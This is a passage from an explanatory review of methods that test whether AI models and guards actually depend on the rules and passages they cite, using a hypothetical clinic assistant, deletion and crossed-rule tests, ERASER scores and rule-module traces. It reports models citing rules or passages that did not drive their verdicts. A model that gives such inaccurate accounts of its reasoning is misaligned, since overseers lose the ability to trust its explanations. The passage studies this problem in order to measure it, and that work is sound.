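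The prompt also limited what all three edits could show, because it cut every rule off after 300 characters, or about 50 words. If the part of the rule that decided a case came later, the models never saw it, and no edit could show whether they would have used it. A second prompt gave the whole rule and told the model to copy out the relevant clause before answering. No model became significantly more accurate with this prompt, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the cases where edits had least effect. The researchers measured only accuracy with the second prompt, so the full text might still have raised the flip rates.

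They also used a probe on the four general-purpose models to measure one pattern of internal activity that separates compliant cases from violations. The edits moved this measurement by 13 to 23 per cent of its usual size, which suggests the rule had only a weak effect on this pattern, though the models may represent the rule elsewhere.

### When the case settles the answer

A good reply to these figures is that a model makes no error by not using the rule when the case alone settles the answer. For example, a bank clerk who sells customers' account details has broken any plausible data protection rule, and a lawyer could say so without looking one up.

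Many of the cases seem to be like this. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a program that only counts words on the same collection of cases. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen violation as more suspect than a randomly chosen compliant case, was 0.90, and 0.93 once the researchers deleted the rules. Guessing would score 0.5. They had already removed the field that states each outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations, so the case descriptions must contain other clues to the answer. They judged that four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined can't show whether a detector uses the rule, because word counting does too well on them.

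Models also respond more to a rule on questions that need it. The earlier study repeated its edits with Llama-3.3-70B on ContractNLI, which asks whether a confidentiality agreement supports a given statement. The statement takes the place of the rule, and the question can't be answered without it. The average flip rate rose from 8 to 32 per cent, with accuracy at 79 per cent. It also rose to 26 per cent on legal questions about tax and privacy policies, but the model was right only half the time on these, so many of the changes may have been guesses.

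To find cases in the original collection that needed the rule, Sadhu and colleagues selected those where each model's verdict was right with the rule and wrong without it. There were between 94 and 187 such cases out of nearly 4,000 for the general-purpose models, and 49 for Llama Guard. When they swapped in an unrelated rule, 73 to 78 per cent of the general-purpose models' verdicts on these cases now changed, as did all of Llama Guard's. The researchers take this to mean that models follow the rule closely when it matters.

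The swap results are less impressive because the subset contains only cases whose verdicts deletion had already changed. A swap also removes the original rule, so most of these verdicts should change again. The swap rate clearly exceeded the null only for Llama-3.1-8B. Negation is more informative because it keeps the rule's wording, and it changed only 33 to 52 per cent of the verdicts it could be tried on, in samples of 31 to 53 cases per general-purpose model. Only six cases were in the subset for all four of these models. If the subset consisted of cases that really require the rule, it should have been much the same for each model. It may instead contain cases on which each model was undecided, where almost any edit could change the verdict.

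The reply defends the verdicts but doesn't show that the rule produced them. It also predicts that models will use the rule when the answer depends on it. To test this prediction, researchers need cases that no one can answer from the facts alone.

### Crossing two rules with two cases

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* includes 208 pairs in which the same case appears once with a rule that forbids the conduct and once with a rule that permits it. The correct answer for the forbidding rule is always "violation", so a detector could score well on these pairs by picking out the rule that sounds strict, without relating it to the case.

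The researchers therefore paired each of two rules with each of two cases. In one example, the first rule lets a bank run simplified checks on a dormant retail account below $1,000 and on a dormant institutional account below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. One case is a retail account and the other is an institutional account, each holding $2,500.

| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
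|---|---|---|
| **Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000** | Violation | Compliant |
| **Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000** | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule appears once with each answer, and so does each case, so neither the rule alone nor the case alone reveals the answer. To get all four cells right, a model must identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. The researchers made 200 such sets across eight domains and used the numerical comparison to set the correct answers. Their word counter scored exactly 0.500.

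Everything else that gives a quick answer did about the same. Two safety classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Probes of the kind described above scored similarly, though the best one trained on the crossed cases themselves reached 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, scored 0.507 when asked to judge each case in a single token (one word or part of a word). When allowed to reason step by step before giving its verdict, the same model scored 0.849 and got all four cells right in 74 per cent of a sample of 40 sets, compared with about 6 per cent expected from guessing.

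The gap between the two ways of answering matters for any test of a cited rule because a model that must answer at once has to combine the rule and the case in a single pass through its network, while a model that writes out its reasoning can do so in steps. The one-word answers in the other study may therefore have understated how well the same models could use a rule. However, the comparison used one prompt and a small model, and the step-by-step version also did far more computation. It shows that this model could use the rule when it had room to reason, but not whether a stronger model could do so in one pass. When the clinic's engineers edit the assistant's rules, they should let it answer as it does in normal use, including its reasoning.

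### A guard that names the right clause

A guard is a model that screens messages, or another model's answers, against a policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) built Latent Policy Guard, which reads a numbered list of rules and answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the number of the rule that the message breaks. Like the clinic assistant's refusals, each "unsafe" answer cites a rule.

Sadhu and colleagues gave this guard 200 violations from the crossed set, each with the rule it broke and four rules from other domains. The guard called 182 of them unsafe and named the right rule 91 to 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the broken rule with its permissive counterpart, which has the limits exchanged, and left the other four rules and the case unchanged. Every verdict should have changed to "safe", but only 7.1 per cent did.

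The guard could easily name the right rule by topic, because the other four rules concerned different subjects. It mostly failed at the harder task of working out what the rule required. Deleting the violated rule changed 44.5 per cent of the verdicts, far more than making it permissive. The guard seems to have reacted to whether the list contained a rule on the subject, and hardly at all to what that rule allowed. Random instability probably doesn't explain this, since reordering the list left 92.5 per cent of verdicts the same and adding more irrelevant rules turned only 2.7 per cent of them to "safe".

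This is the clearest case so far in which the citation identifies the right rule but the decision hardly depends on the rule's content. However, the permissive version differed from the original only in which limit went with which category, and a guard that processes the text superficially could easily miss that. A plainer exception, like "except to the patient's employer", would more fairly test whether the clinic's assistant uses its rule's text at all.

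Li and colleagues had earlier run a removal test on three other models. When they deleted every rule, the models called almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. Deleting only the rules that a message broke suggested a weaker dependence on the rules. The verdict changed to "safe" in 64 per cent of cases for Qwen3-4B and in only 36 per cent for DynaGuard-8B, a guard built specifically to apply policies that users supply. In the remaining cases, the models still called the message unsafe even though it broke none of the rules left on the list. Qwen3-4B's figure rose to 82 per cent when it reasoned before answering, which fits the result from the crossed cases.

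Deleting a rule can also change results by freeing space for other input. On a benchmark of long conversations, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that Latent Policy Guard scored 0.68 with the correct policy, 0.69 with a policy for an unrelated case and 0.91 with none. The guard could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the policy mostly pushed out useful parts of the conversation. The swap shows that the policy's content had almost no effect, which a test that only deleted the policy would have missed.

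### Deleting a rule that other text repeats

Deleting a rule may not change a decision because the rest of the prompt is enough to produce it. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models loan applications, grade appeals and emergency triage cases, with explicit criteria for each, such as a minimum credit score of 680 for a loan. Each set of criteria also included a rule that personal narratives, such as an applicant's account of hardship, were inadmissible.

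The researchers added an emotional story to some versions of each case and a neutral passage of about the same length to others. They measured the story's effect as the approval rate with the story minus the rate with the neutral passage. They then repeated the experiment without the rule against narratives, first with the story in its own block and then among the facts of the case.

| | Rule present | Rule deleted |
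|---|---|---|
| Story in its own block | −0.8 points | −0.3 points |
| Story among the facts | +1.1 points | +2.4 points |

All four differences are small enough to be due to chance. Deleting the rule changed the story's effect by only 0.9 points, averaged over both placements. A model that cited this rule as its reason for disregarding a hardship story would probably have disregarded the story anyway.

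This result doesn't mean the models ignored rules in general. Chun and Elkins left the other criteria in place, and a model that applies a credit-score threshold would disregard a hardship story anyway. As a check, they also changed facts that did matter, for example by raising a credit score from 672 to 700, and the models responded correctly 82 per cent of the time. In the versions with a separate block, the instruction not to use the story apparently also appeared in the block's label, so the deletion removed only one of two copies.

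If the clinic's system prompt also contains the line "always protect patients' privacy", deleting the confidentiality rule leaves much of the rule's content in the prompt. The engineers should read the whole prompt for such lines and test one version with both the rule and those lines removed.

Removing only a rule's name also leaves open whether a model relied on the rule's content. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had models choose which of five legal holdings fitted an excerpt from a court decision. When they replaced the precedent's name in the excerpt with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice in at most 22 per cent of cases. But the text around the name still described the law, so the models could have relied on the precedent's content even without its name.

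### Separating the rule's effect from the effect of its wording

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the effects of a policy's wording and of its content in models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions comply with a safety policy. They first ran the same prompt several times to see how often a verdict changed by itself, which happened in 0.7 to 6.8 per cent of comparisons. They then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning and calculated

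excess flips = *P*(verdict changes after rewriting) − *P*(verdict changes on a rerun).

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerated. One type of rewrite, which moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front, changed 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond the rerun rate for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The clinic's rule has an exception for patients who consent, so a paraphrase that moves that exception would be a sensible control.

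The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. This changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of more than 500 changes, only one went in the wrong direction, from "safe" under the strict policy to "unsafe" under the lenient one.

In Weng and colleagues' tests, real changes to a policy had effects several times larger than rewrites that kept its meaning, and almost always in the right direction. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judges react with comparable strength to both. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge they tested, the equivalent rewrites changed verdicts no more often than a rerun did, while the lenient policy changed 59 per cent of them.

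These judges clearly used the policy, unlike most of the models in the deletion studies. They were more capable, and the researchers had filled much of their sample with cases that human annotators labelled differently under strict and lenient standards, so the answer often depended on the policy.

Even capable models can fail to follow a policy when it changes, however. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same image under a policy that allows it and another that blocks it. A medical photograph, for instance, might be acceptable under a policy for health education but not under one for family viewing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both cases correctly for 19 per cent of pairs, GPT-5.4 for 46 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash for 51 per cent. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such pairs did so for 72 per cent. Some of the failures may come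 from misreading the image rather than disregarding the policy.

Tests that swap one legal authority for another need controls for wording just as much. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, models read the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and decided whether the state had violated a named article, such as the right to private life. The models then judged the same facts under a different article, such as the ban on torture. Among five models that took both tests, swapping the article changed 31 to 59 per cent of verdicts, and rewording the original question changed 14 to 23 per cent. Phrasing could therefore account for some of the article's apparent effect.

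An unchanged verdict can also be correct there, because the facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also selected cases where the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two. In those cases, a model that follows the article in the question has to change its answer.

### Moral principles

Most of the rules in these studies are laws, regulations or platform policies, and the results may not carry over to moral principles. Regulations often contain details that nobody could guess, such as a limit of $1,000 or a deadline of 90 days. A model that answers correctly on cases near the limit must have seen the limit somewhere. But a model can learn a familiar principle like confidentiality from ordinary text, so deleting the written rule will probably change its decisions less.

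*MedConstBench* (2026) gives some evidence for this from medical ethics. It gave ten models four different "constitutions", written sets of principles meant to steer a model's answers, and scored the answers on four moral principles. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed most. Scores for beneficence, the duty to do good for the patient, were already high without a constitution and barely moved. The written principles thus had the most effect where the models' default scores left room for change. But these scores are averages over many answers, so they don't show whether a principle decided any one of them.

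The effect of reversing a rule is also harder to interpret when the rule is moral. If the clinic's engineers change the rule to "disclose health information to third parties without the patient's consent" and the assistant still refuses, it may have read the new rule correctly and declined to follow it because of its safety training, which developers may well want. The refusal would show that the reversed rule does not control the assistant, but not that the original rule had no influence.

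The permissive version avoids most of this difficulty if the permission is reasonable. The engineers could write that the clinic carries out medical examinations for employers, that patients agree to this when they register, and that the rule therefore does not apply to the patient's employer. They would test this version alongside a reworded original and an equally long version that makes an exception for someone else, such as the patient's insurer. If the assistant gives the employer the diagnosis only under the permissive version, its decision depends on the rule's text about employers. If it refuses under that version as often as it did with the rule deleted, the rule's text has little effect on this decision, whatever the assistant cites.

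## Do the passages cited as reasons carry the decision?

An assistant can cite facts of the case as well as a rule. When the clinic's assistant refuses the employer, it quotes the sentence "no consent on file" from the patient's records. Engineers can check whether the refusal depends on that sentence by running the assistant once without it and once with only that sentence. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turns these two runs into scores. It is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive.

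Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to its original decision. Then

comprehensiveness score = *p*(full input) − *p*(input without the cited passages)

sufficiency score = *p*(full input) − *p*(cited passages alone).

If the cited passages produced the decision, removing them should lower the model's confidence in it, so the comprehensiveness score should be high. The model should stay confident when given only those passages, so the sufficiency score should be low. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident after the passages were removed.

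The clinic's engineers use the refusal rate over 100 runs as the probability.

| What the assistant reads | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The full message and file | 0.99 |
| Everything except "no consent on file" | 0.92 |
| Only "no consent on file" | 0.20 |

The cited reason does poorly on both measures. Its comprehensiveness score is 0.99 − 0.92 = 0.07, so the refusal hardly depends on the sentence. Its sufficiency score is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the sentence alone rarely produces a refusal.

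But an assistant that followed the rule could also produce both results. In the third version, the four words contain no request, so the assistant had nothing to refuse. In the second, a file that doesn't mention consent gives the assistant no reason to think the patient has agreed. An assistant that applied the rule perfectly would still refuse and would score close to zero on comprehensiveness. When a rule depends on something being absent, changing the fact, as the engineers did by adding a consent form, is a better test than deleting the sentence that states it.

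### Cut-offs, random passages and empty inputs

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of quoting a passage, so researchers have to choose how many words count as the reason. DeYoung and colleagues first took the highest-scoring words, using the average number that people had marked in that dataset. Because any single cut-off is arbitrary, they also removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and averaged the falls in probability. For the sufficiency score, they kept those words instead of removing them. A method does well on these averages if it ranks the words that matter most near the top.

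Other researchers average differently. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) uses the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts only how often the model's decision changes, not smaller changes in probability. By that measure, removing the clinic's sentence would have no effect, because refusal remains by far the most common outcome. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

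A score also means little without a comparison to the scores for other passages of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues used randomly ranked words as a baseline. For film reviews, the random words averaged 0.058 on comprehensiveness and 0.330 on sufficiency, where lower is better. Words chosen by LIME, a method that runs a model on many altered copies of a text to estimate how much each word matters, did clearly better, at 0.187 and 0.093. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the words to which the model gave most attention scored 0.010 and 0.022, against 0.000 and 0.005 for random words, which is slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency.

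The clinic's engineers should also delete other short sentences from the file, one at a time, such as the one giving the patient's preferred appointment time. If a deletion typically lowers the refusal rate to 0.93, the consent sentence is no more important to the decision than the others.

A model may also favour one answer whatever it reads. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe a model that looks for personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. For a harmless comment, people had marked no words as the reason, and this empty reason got an almost perfect sufficiency score because the model labels an empty comment "no attack".

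Their remedy is to compare each score with the "null difference", the fall in probability when the model reads nothing. Leaving out some limits that keep the results between 0 and 1, their formulas come to

normalised comprehensiveness score = [*p*(full) − *p*(without the passages)] / [*p*(full) − *p*(empty)]

normalised sufficiency score = [*p*(passages alone) − *p*(empty)] / [*p*(full) − *p*(empty)].

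Higher is better for both normalised scores. If the clinic's assistant refuses an empty message 4 per cent of the time, the null difference is 0.95. The consent sentence then scores 0.07 / 0.95, or about 0.07, for comprehensiveness and 0.16 / 0.95, or about 0.17, for sufficiency. The sentence still looks as weak as before, so the assistant's behaviour on empty input does not explain the sentence's poor scores.

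### Scoring a principle

The scores are based on treating each reason as a passage of text, but a principle such as confidentiality is not a passage. Engineers can instead score the passages that state the conditions for applying the rule. The confidentiality rule applies only when all three of its conditions hold, so it was unreasonable to expect the consent sentence alone to produce the refusal.

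The two scores therefore need different passages. For the sufficiency score, the engineers should keep all three conditions in a short message that still makes a request. For the comprehensiveness score, they should remove the conditions one at a time, because removing all three would leave almost nothing to refuse, and the score would be high whatever had caused the refusal.

They can also score the rule's own clause in the system prompt. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, developed a version for language models that answer questions about long documents and cite sentences from them. The user's question always stays in place, and only the document's sentences come and go. The two scores are

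probability drop = log *p*(answer | document) − log *p*(answer | document without the cited sentences)

probability hold = log *p*(answer | cited sentences alone) − log *p*(answer | document).

Higher values are better for both measures. Adding them cancels the term for the full document and leaves a comparison of the cited sentences alone with everything else alone. With the clinic's figures for the consent sentence, the sum is log(0.20 / 0.92), or about −1.5, so the rest of the input supports the refusal far better than the sentence does.

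To score the rule this way, the engineers vary only the rules and leave the employer's message and the patient's file unchanged. The comprehensiveness score is the drop in the refusal rate they already measured when they deleted the rule, 0.99 − 0.93 = 0.06. Suppose the assistant refuses 97 per cent of the time when the confidentiality rule is its only rule, and 90 per cent of the time when it has no rules. The rule's sufficiency score is then 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. That looks excellent, but an unrelated rule would probably score no worse than 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, the score with no rules. Normalising against that score gives 0.06 / 0.09 = 0.67 for comprehensiveness and (0.09 − 0.02) / 0.09 = 0.78 for sufficiency.

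These normalised values are high because the confidentiality rule accounts for most of the rule layer's effect. But the whole layer adds only 9 refusals in 100, and dividing by such a small difference makes a minor influence look like a major one, so the engineers should report the raw scores too. The ratios are also very uncertain with 100 runs of each version.

Chuang and colleagues used the combined score to choose among citations and then to train a model to cite better. An overall measure of citation quality rose from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o produced that measure by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so the gain shows better support but not necessarily a closer match to what had produced the answers. The combined score also tended to favour longer citations, so the researchers padded the shorter citations in the training pairs with random nearby sentences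 to stop the model from learning simply to cite more. Length matters just as much for a cited reason, since an assistant that cited its entire input would get a perfect sufficiency score.

Sometimes the reason is free text that doesn't quote any passage. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) proposes versions of both scores for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in sentences. The thesis also describes an earlier test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, which removes the parts of the input that most influenced the written explanation and checks whether the model's answers get worse. The test then removes the parts that most influenced the answer and checks the explanation. For the clinic, this would mean testing the passages that led the assistant to write "confidentiality", whether or not it quoted them.

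### Hate speech

Researchers have long used the two scores in content moderation. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified any label other than normal. These labellers marked between five and six words on average, so the researchers scored each model's five most important words.

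The best classifiers used BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once. One version learned only from the labels, and another also learned to direct its attention to the words people had marked. The researchers picked each model's top five words twice, once with LIME and once by the model's attention.

| Model | How the five words were chosen | Comprehensiveness score | Sufficiency score |
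|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained on marked words | LIME | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained on marked words | Attention | 0.424 | 0.160 |

The results for LIME's words are strong. Removing five words from an average post of about 23 lowered the model's predicted probability by 44 to 50 points, and keeping only those five left it almost as high as with the full post. But Mathew and colleagues give no figures for removing random words, and five words are more than a fifth of the post.

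Training on the marked words made LIME's five words more important to the model's decisions, but they overlapped slightly less with the words people had chosen. The words that received the most attention became less important to the decisions and also overlapped less with people's choices, even though the training had targeted the model's attention.

Good scores here do not show that a moderation policy produced the verdict. Suppose a platform removes a post, citing its ban on attacking people for their religion, and the scores show that the verdict depended on a slur in the post. A model that removed every post containing that slur, including posts that quote it to complain about it, would score just as well. To tell whether the model applied the policy or only reacted to the word, the platform would have to test posts that contain the slur but don't break the policy, and posts that break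 the policy without using the slur.

### Shortened inputs

Deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data, so its confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar and not because it has lost a reason. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measured this effect by training a second model on both ordinary texts and texts with some words hidden. The two models were almost equally accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive, at 92.9 and 92.4 per cent. For words chosen by LIME, the comprehensiveness score was 52.4 points for the ordinary model and 45.8 for the second, and the sufficiency scores were 2.0 and 5.9. Both scores were better for the ordinary model, so unfamiliar input probably made the explanations look a little better than they were, though the second model may also have learned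 to use different words.

Carton and colleagues went further and trained models only on the passages that people had marked. On four of six datasets, these models were more accurate on the marked passages than models trained on full texts, although the gain was clear on only one. Retraining is a good way to learn whether a passage contains enough information for the task, but it is less useful to the clinic because the retrained model would no longer be the assistant that refused the employer.

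A milder remedy is to partly erase words instead of deleting them. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the "soft" scores described in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) set some of those numbers to zero at random. The sufficiency score keeps more of the numbers for more important words, while the comprehensiveness score removes more of them.

Blurring can reverse the result. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained classifiers on the HateXplain posts and scored them both ways, using the models' attention to rank the words. Of the ten set-ups they list, the one with the worst ordinary sufficiency score (0.293) had the best soft score (0.092). The one with the best ordinary score (−0.033) had the third-worst soft score (0.334). The two scores can't both be good measures of the same thing, and the results don't show which one to trust.

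The clinic's engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by replacing text instead of removing it. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons, so some American banks face a similar problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that replaces an applicant's details, one group at a time, with those of a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, so every version is still a complete application. The clinic could replace the consent line with the matching line from the file of a patient whose records it had properly released.

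*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unsuited to the explanations language models give of themselves, because deleting even a comma can change a model's output. This is a good reason to distrust a single deletion, but a weaker objection to a test that uses reruns and random deletions as controls.

### When the two scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rank two explanations of the same decision in opposite orders. Carton and colleagues give examples from different tasks that show how far apart the scores can be. In one example, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults, and people had marked only one. The marked insult alone kept the model fully confident that the comment was an attack, but deleting it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001.

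The opposite happened when a model had to judge whether two sentences contradicted each other. One said that a man "sits" on a couch and the other that he is "laying down" on it. People marked those words as the reason. Deleting them removed nearly all the model's confidence, but the words alone were almost useless to it.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, such conflicts need not mean that either score is a bad measurement. Citing a passage can mean that the decision depends on it or that it is enough to support the decision, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which is meant. When a loan is refused, official guidance requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the notice is meant partly to help applicants see where they fell short. Even so, the researchers find that this setting justifies only some of the choices in the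 Wells Fargo procedure.

An employer who reads "no consent on file" will conclude that a signed form would change the answer, so the clinic should probably test whether the decision depends on the missing consent. The comprehensiveness score tests this more directly than the sufficiency score, and editing the file to include a consent form tests it even more directly. The engineers should choose their main score before they see the results, or they may be tempted to report whichever makes the assistant look best.

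### Good reasons with bad scores

Carton and colleagues tested reasons marked by people on six datasets and found that they often did not score well. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, the marked passages had comprehensiveness scores of only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the datasets, the passages also had worse sufficiency scores with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler methods. The scores could keep shifting during training even after accuracy had settled.

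The scores are meant to measure whether the model used a reason, not how good the reason is, so a sound reason that the model did not use should score badly. The finding is a problem mainly for researchers who use human-marked passages as the standard for faithfulness. *ERASER* therefore measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness, and calls the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Moral judgments need the same separation. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models give for their verdicts on everyday ethical cases, and treats any similarity as a description of the stated reasons, not as evidence of what caused the models' answers.

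### Redundant reasons

The comment with two insults shows a harder problem with testing by deletion. If two passages in the clinic's file record that the patient has not consented, deleting one may not change the decision, even if the assistant relied on that passage. The engineers can handle this case by deleting both.

Carton and colleagues suggest looking for unnoticed repetition by deleting a growing random share of the cited words and plotting how both scores change. If the sufficiency score stays steady while the comprehensiveness score quickly worsens, the citation probably contains several passages that could each support the decision alone. If both change slowly, much of the citation is probably irrelevant. A citation as short as the clinic's gives few points to plot.

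A cited passage can also be redundant because the model learned the same information in training, which deleting passages doesn't remove. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied this in *Cited but Unused*, using six small open models that answered factual questions from supplied passages and cited them. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, while one that kept to the original had used its memory.

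Between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. For one model, the share rose from 4.6 per cent when the false date was off by 2 to 5 years to 16.3 per cent when it was off by 120 to 200 years. A model seems more likely to answer from memory when an edit is implausible, which is a reason to keep edits to the clinic's file believable. The four larger models cited a passage for 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that came from memory, about as often as for their other answers, so a citation did not show that the model had used the passage.

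Abbas and colleagues then tested whether removal scores could identify which answers the model had drawn from memory, measured by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. A score based on deleting the cited passage averaged 0.594, and one based on keeping only that passage averaged 0.674. *ContextCite* (2024), a method that estimates each passage's influence from many random deletions, scored 0.507 on the one model they tried it with. They argue that deletion withdraws support from every possible answer at once and doesn't force the model to choose between the passage and its memory. If other passages or its memory still supply the answer, the model's confidence barely falls, whichever source it had used.

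The best signal, which compared the model's certainty about the disputed fact with and without the passages, averaged 0.79, but it mostly detected what the model already knew. One model could produce the original answer without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the passage when the passage said something else. Similarly, the clinic's assistant may have used the consent sentence even though it would usually refuse without it.

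## What do traces and ablations show when the rules are a separate module?

Deleting a rule from a prompt can show that a decision depends on it, but a language model leaves no readable record of how it used the rule. A separate rule module can record which rules it applied and to what facts, and engineers can often switch a rule off without changing the language model's input.

Suppose the clinic moves its rules out of the system prompt and into a module that applies them by logic. A language model still reads the employer's message and the patient's file, and passes the relevant facts to the module. The language model also reaches its own verdict, and the assistant still refuses if either verdict is a refusal.

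### How GRACE reaches a decision

GRACE, the design for a therapy assistant mentioned earlier, has a separate rule module. Jahn and colleagues base this Moral Module on the philosopher John Horty's default logic. A default links a type of fact to a type of action and holds unless a stronger default defeats it. It "fires" when its condition is true of the case. If two defaults fire and their actions are incompatible, a priority order settles the conflict, provided it ranks that pair.

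Their hypothetical assistant starts with two defaults. The privacy default is to protect sensitive information, and the wishes default, which takes priority, is to follow any wish the patient states.

A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The Moral Module classes his location as sensitive, so the privacy default applies. The wishes default doesn't apply because he hasn't stated a wish. The module passes on only one permitted type of action, which is protecting the location. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the AI agent, can't alert the emergency services without revealing where he is, so it may do nothing. Doing nothing discloses no data, so the Guard allows it.

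Every module has worked as designed, and the result is terrible. To fix this, GRACE has a Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer, who objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module had never permitted reporting, so the fault lies in its rules. The module then adds a default to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy, the only default that had fired.

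Now the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three defaults fire. Reporting the risk would reveal his location, so reporting conflicts with privacy and defeats it. Reporting also conflicts with his wish, and no priority covers that pair, because the wishes default had not fired when the Moral Advisor objected. The Moral Module therefore outputs two permitted types of action, reporting the risk and following the wish.

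The Decision-Making Module has to choose between them. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it might estimate how likely the patient is to harm himself, or whether an intervention would succeed. If the module proposes to phone someone, the Guard checks that the call counts as reporting the risk, and might reject it if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

### What an execution trace records

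Suppose the assistant phones the emergency services and says it did so because it must report foreseeable harm. The execution trace would confirm that the reporting default fired, show which facts triggered it, and confirm that it defeated privacy. But the default only permitted the call, and the Moral Module's part of the trace would be identical if the assistant had followed the patient's wish and done nothing. The learned component's own assessment decided between calling and doing nothing, and an explanation that cites only the rule leaves this out.

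The trace also shows that a rule can fire without affecting the outcome. The privacy default fired on the second message too, but the Moral Module would have output the same two permitted actions without it. An auditor who listed every rule that fired as a reason for the decision would include one that made no difference.

Traces are most reliable for showing the order of events. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) discuss systems in which a formal process model determines each step and a language model carries it out. They call the process trace "faithful by construction", whereas a language model's explanation is a reconstruction that may not match its computation.

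One of Rombach and colleagues' examples comes from drug manufacturing, where a language model rates a fault as minor, major or critical. The software can verify that the rating step ran when it should have, that the answer was one of the three ratings, and that a critical rating led to a notice to the regulator. It can't verify that the rating was correct, so an auditor would need a separate account of the evidence the model used. The paper is a research agenda, and they have yet to show that the approach works in practice.

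A rule can also run correctly on a wrong or missing fact. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that checks customer-service chats against a company's code of ethics. One of its rules classes an answer as unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant to the question. In one example, a customer asks about a product's features and the chat agent replies that it is environmentally friendly. The program has no information about whether the slogan is relevant, so it treats the slogan as irrelevant by default and returns "unethical". If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program no longer returns that verdict.

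The trace of the original verdict would be accurate, but one of the "facts" in it was only the absence of information. The clinic's rule has the same weakness. Its trace for the employer's message might read:

1. Facts from the language model: the request is for a diagnosis, the sender is a third party, no consent found.
2. Rule module: the confidentiality rule applies; refuse.
3. Learned component: refuse.
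4. Assistant: refuse.

"No consent found" could mean that the patient has not consented or that the language model missed the form. The engineers have to read the file to find out which. The trace also doesn't show that the rule made a difference, and its third line gives reason to doubt that it did.

### Working out reasons from the rule itself

When a rule is a logical formula, engineers can calculate which facts its verdict depends on. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, do this for HERA, a program that judges actions by formal versions of ethical principles. One of these is a do-no-harm principle, by which an action is permissible if, for every consequence *c*,

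Bad(*c*) → ¬Causes(action, *c*).

In words, if a consequence is bad, the action must not cause it.

They look for sufficient and necessary reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. A necessary reason is a minimal condition that must hold for the verdict to stand.

In their example, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would send it towards a second person. The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever. The sufficient reason is that the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever would cause it. Each half of that reason is also necessary, because pulling the lever would be permissible if the death were not bad or if doing so did not cause it.

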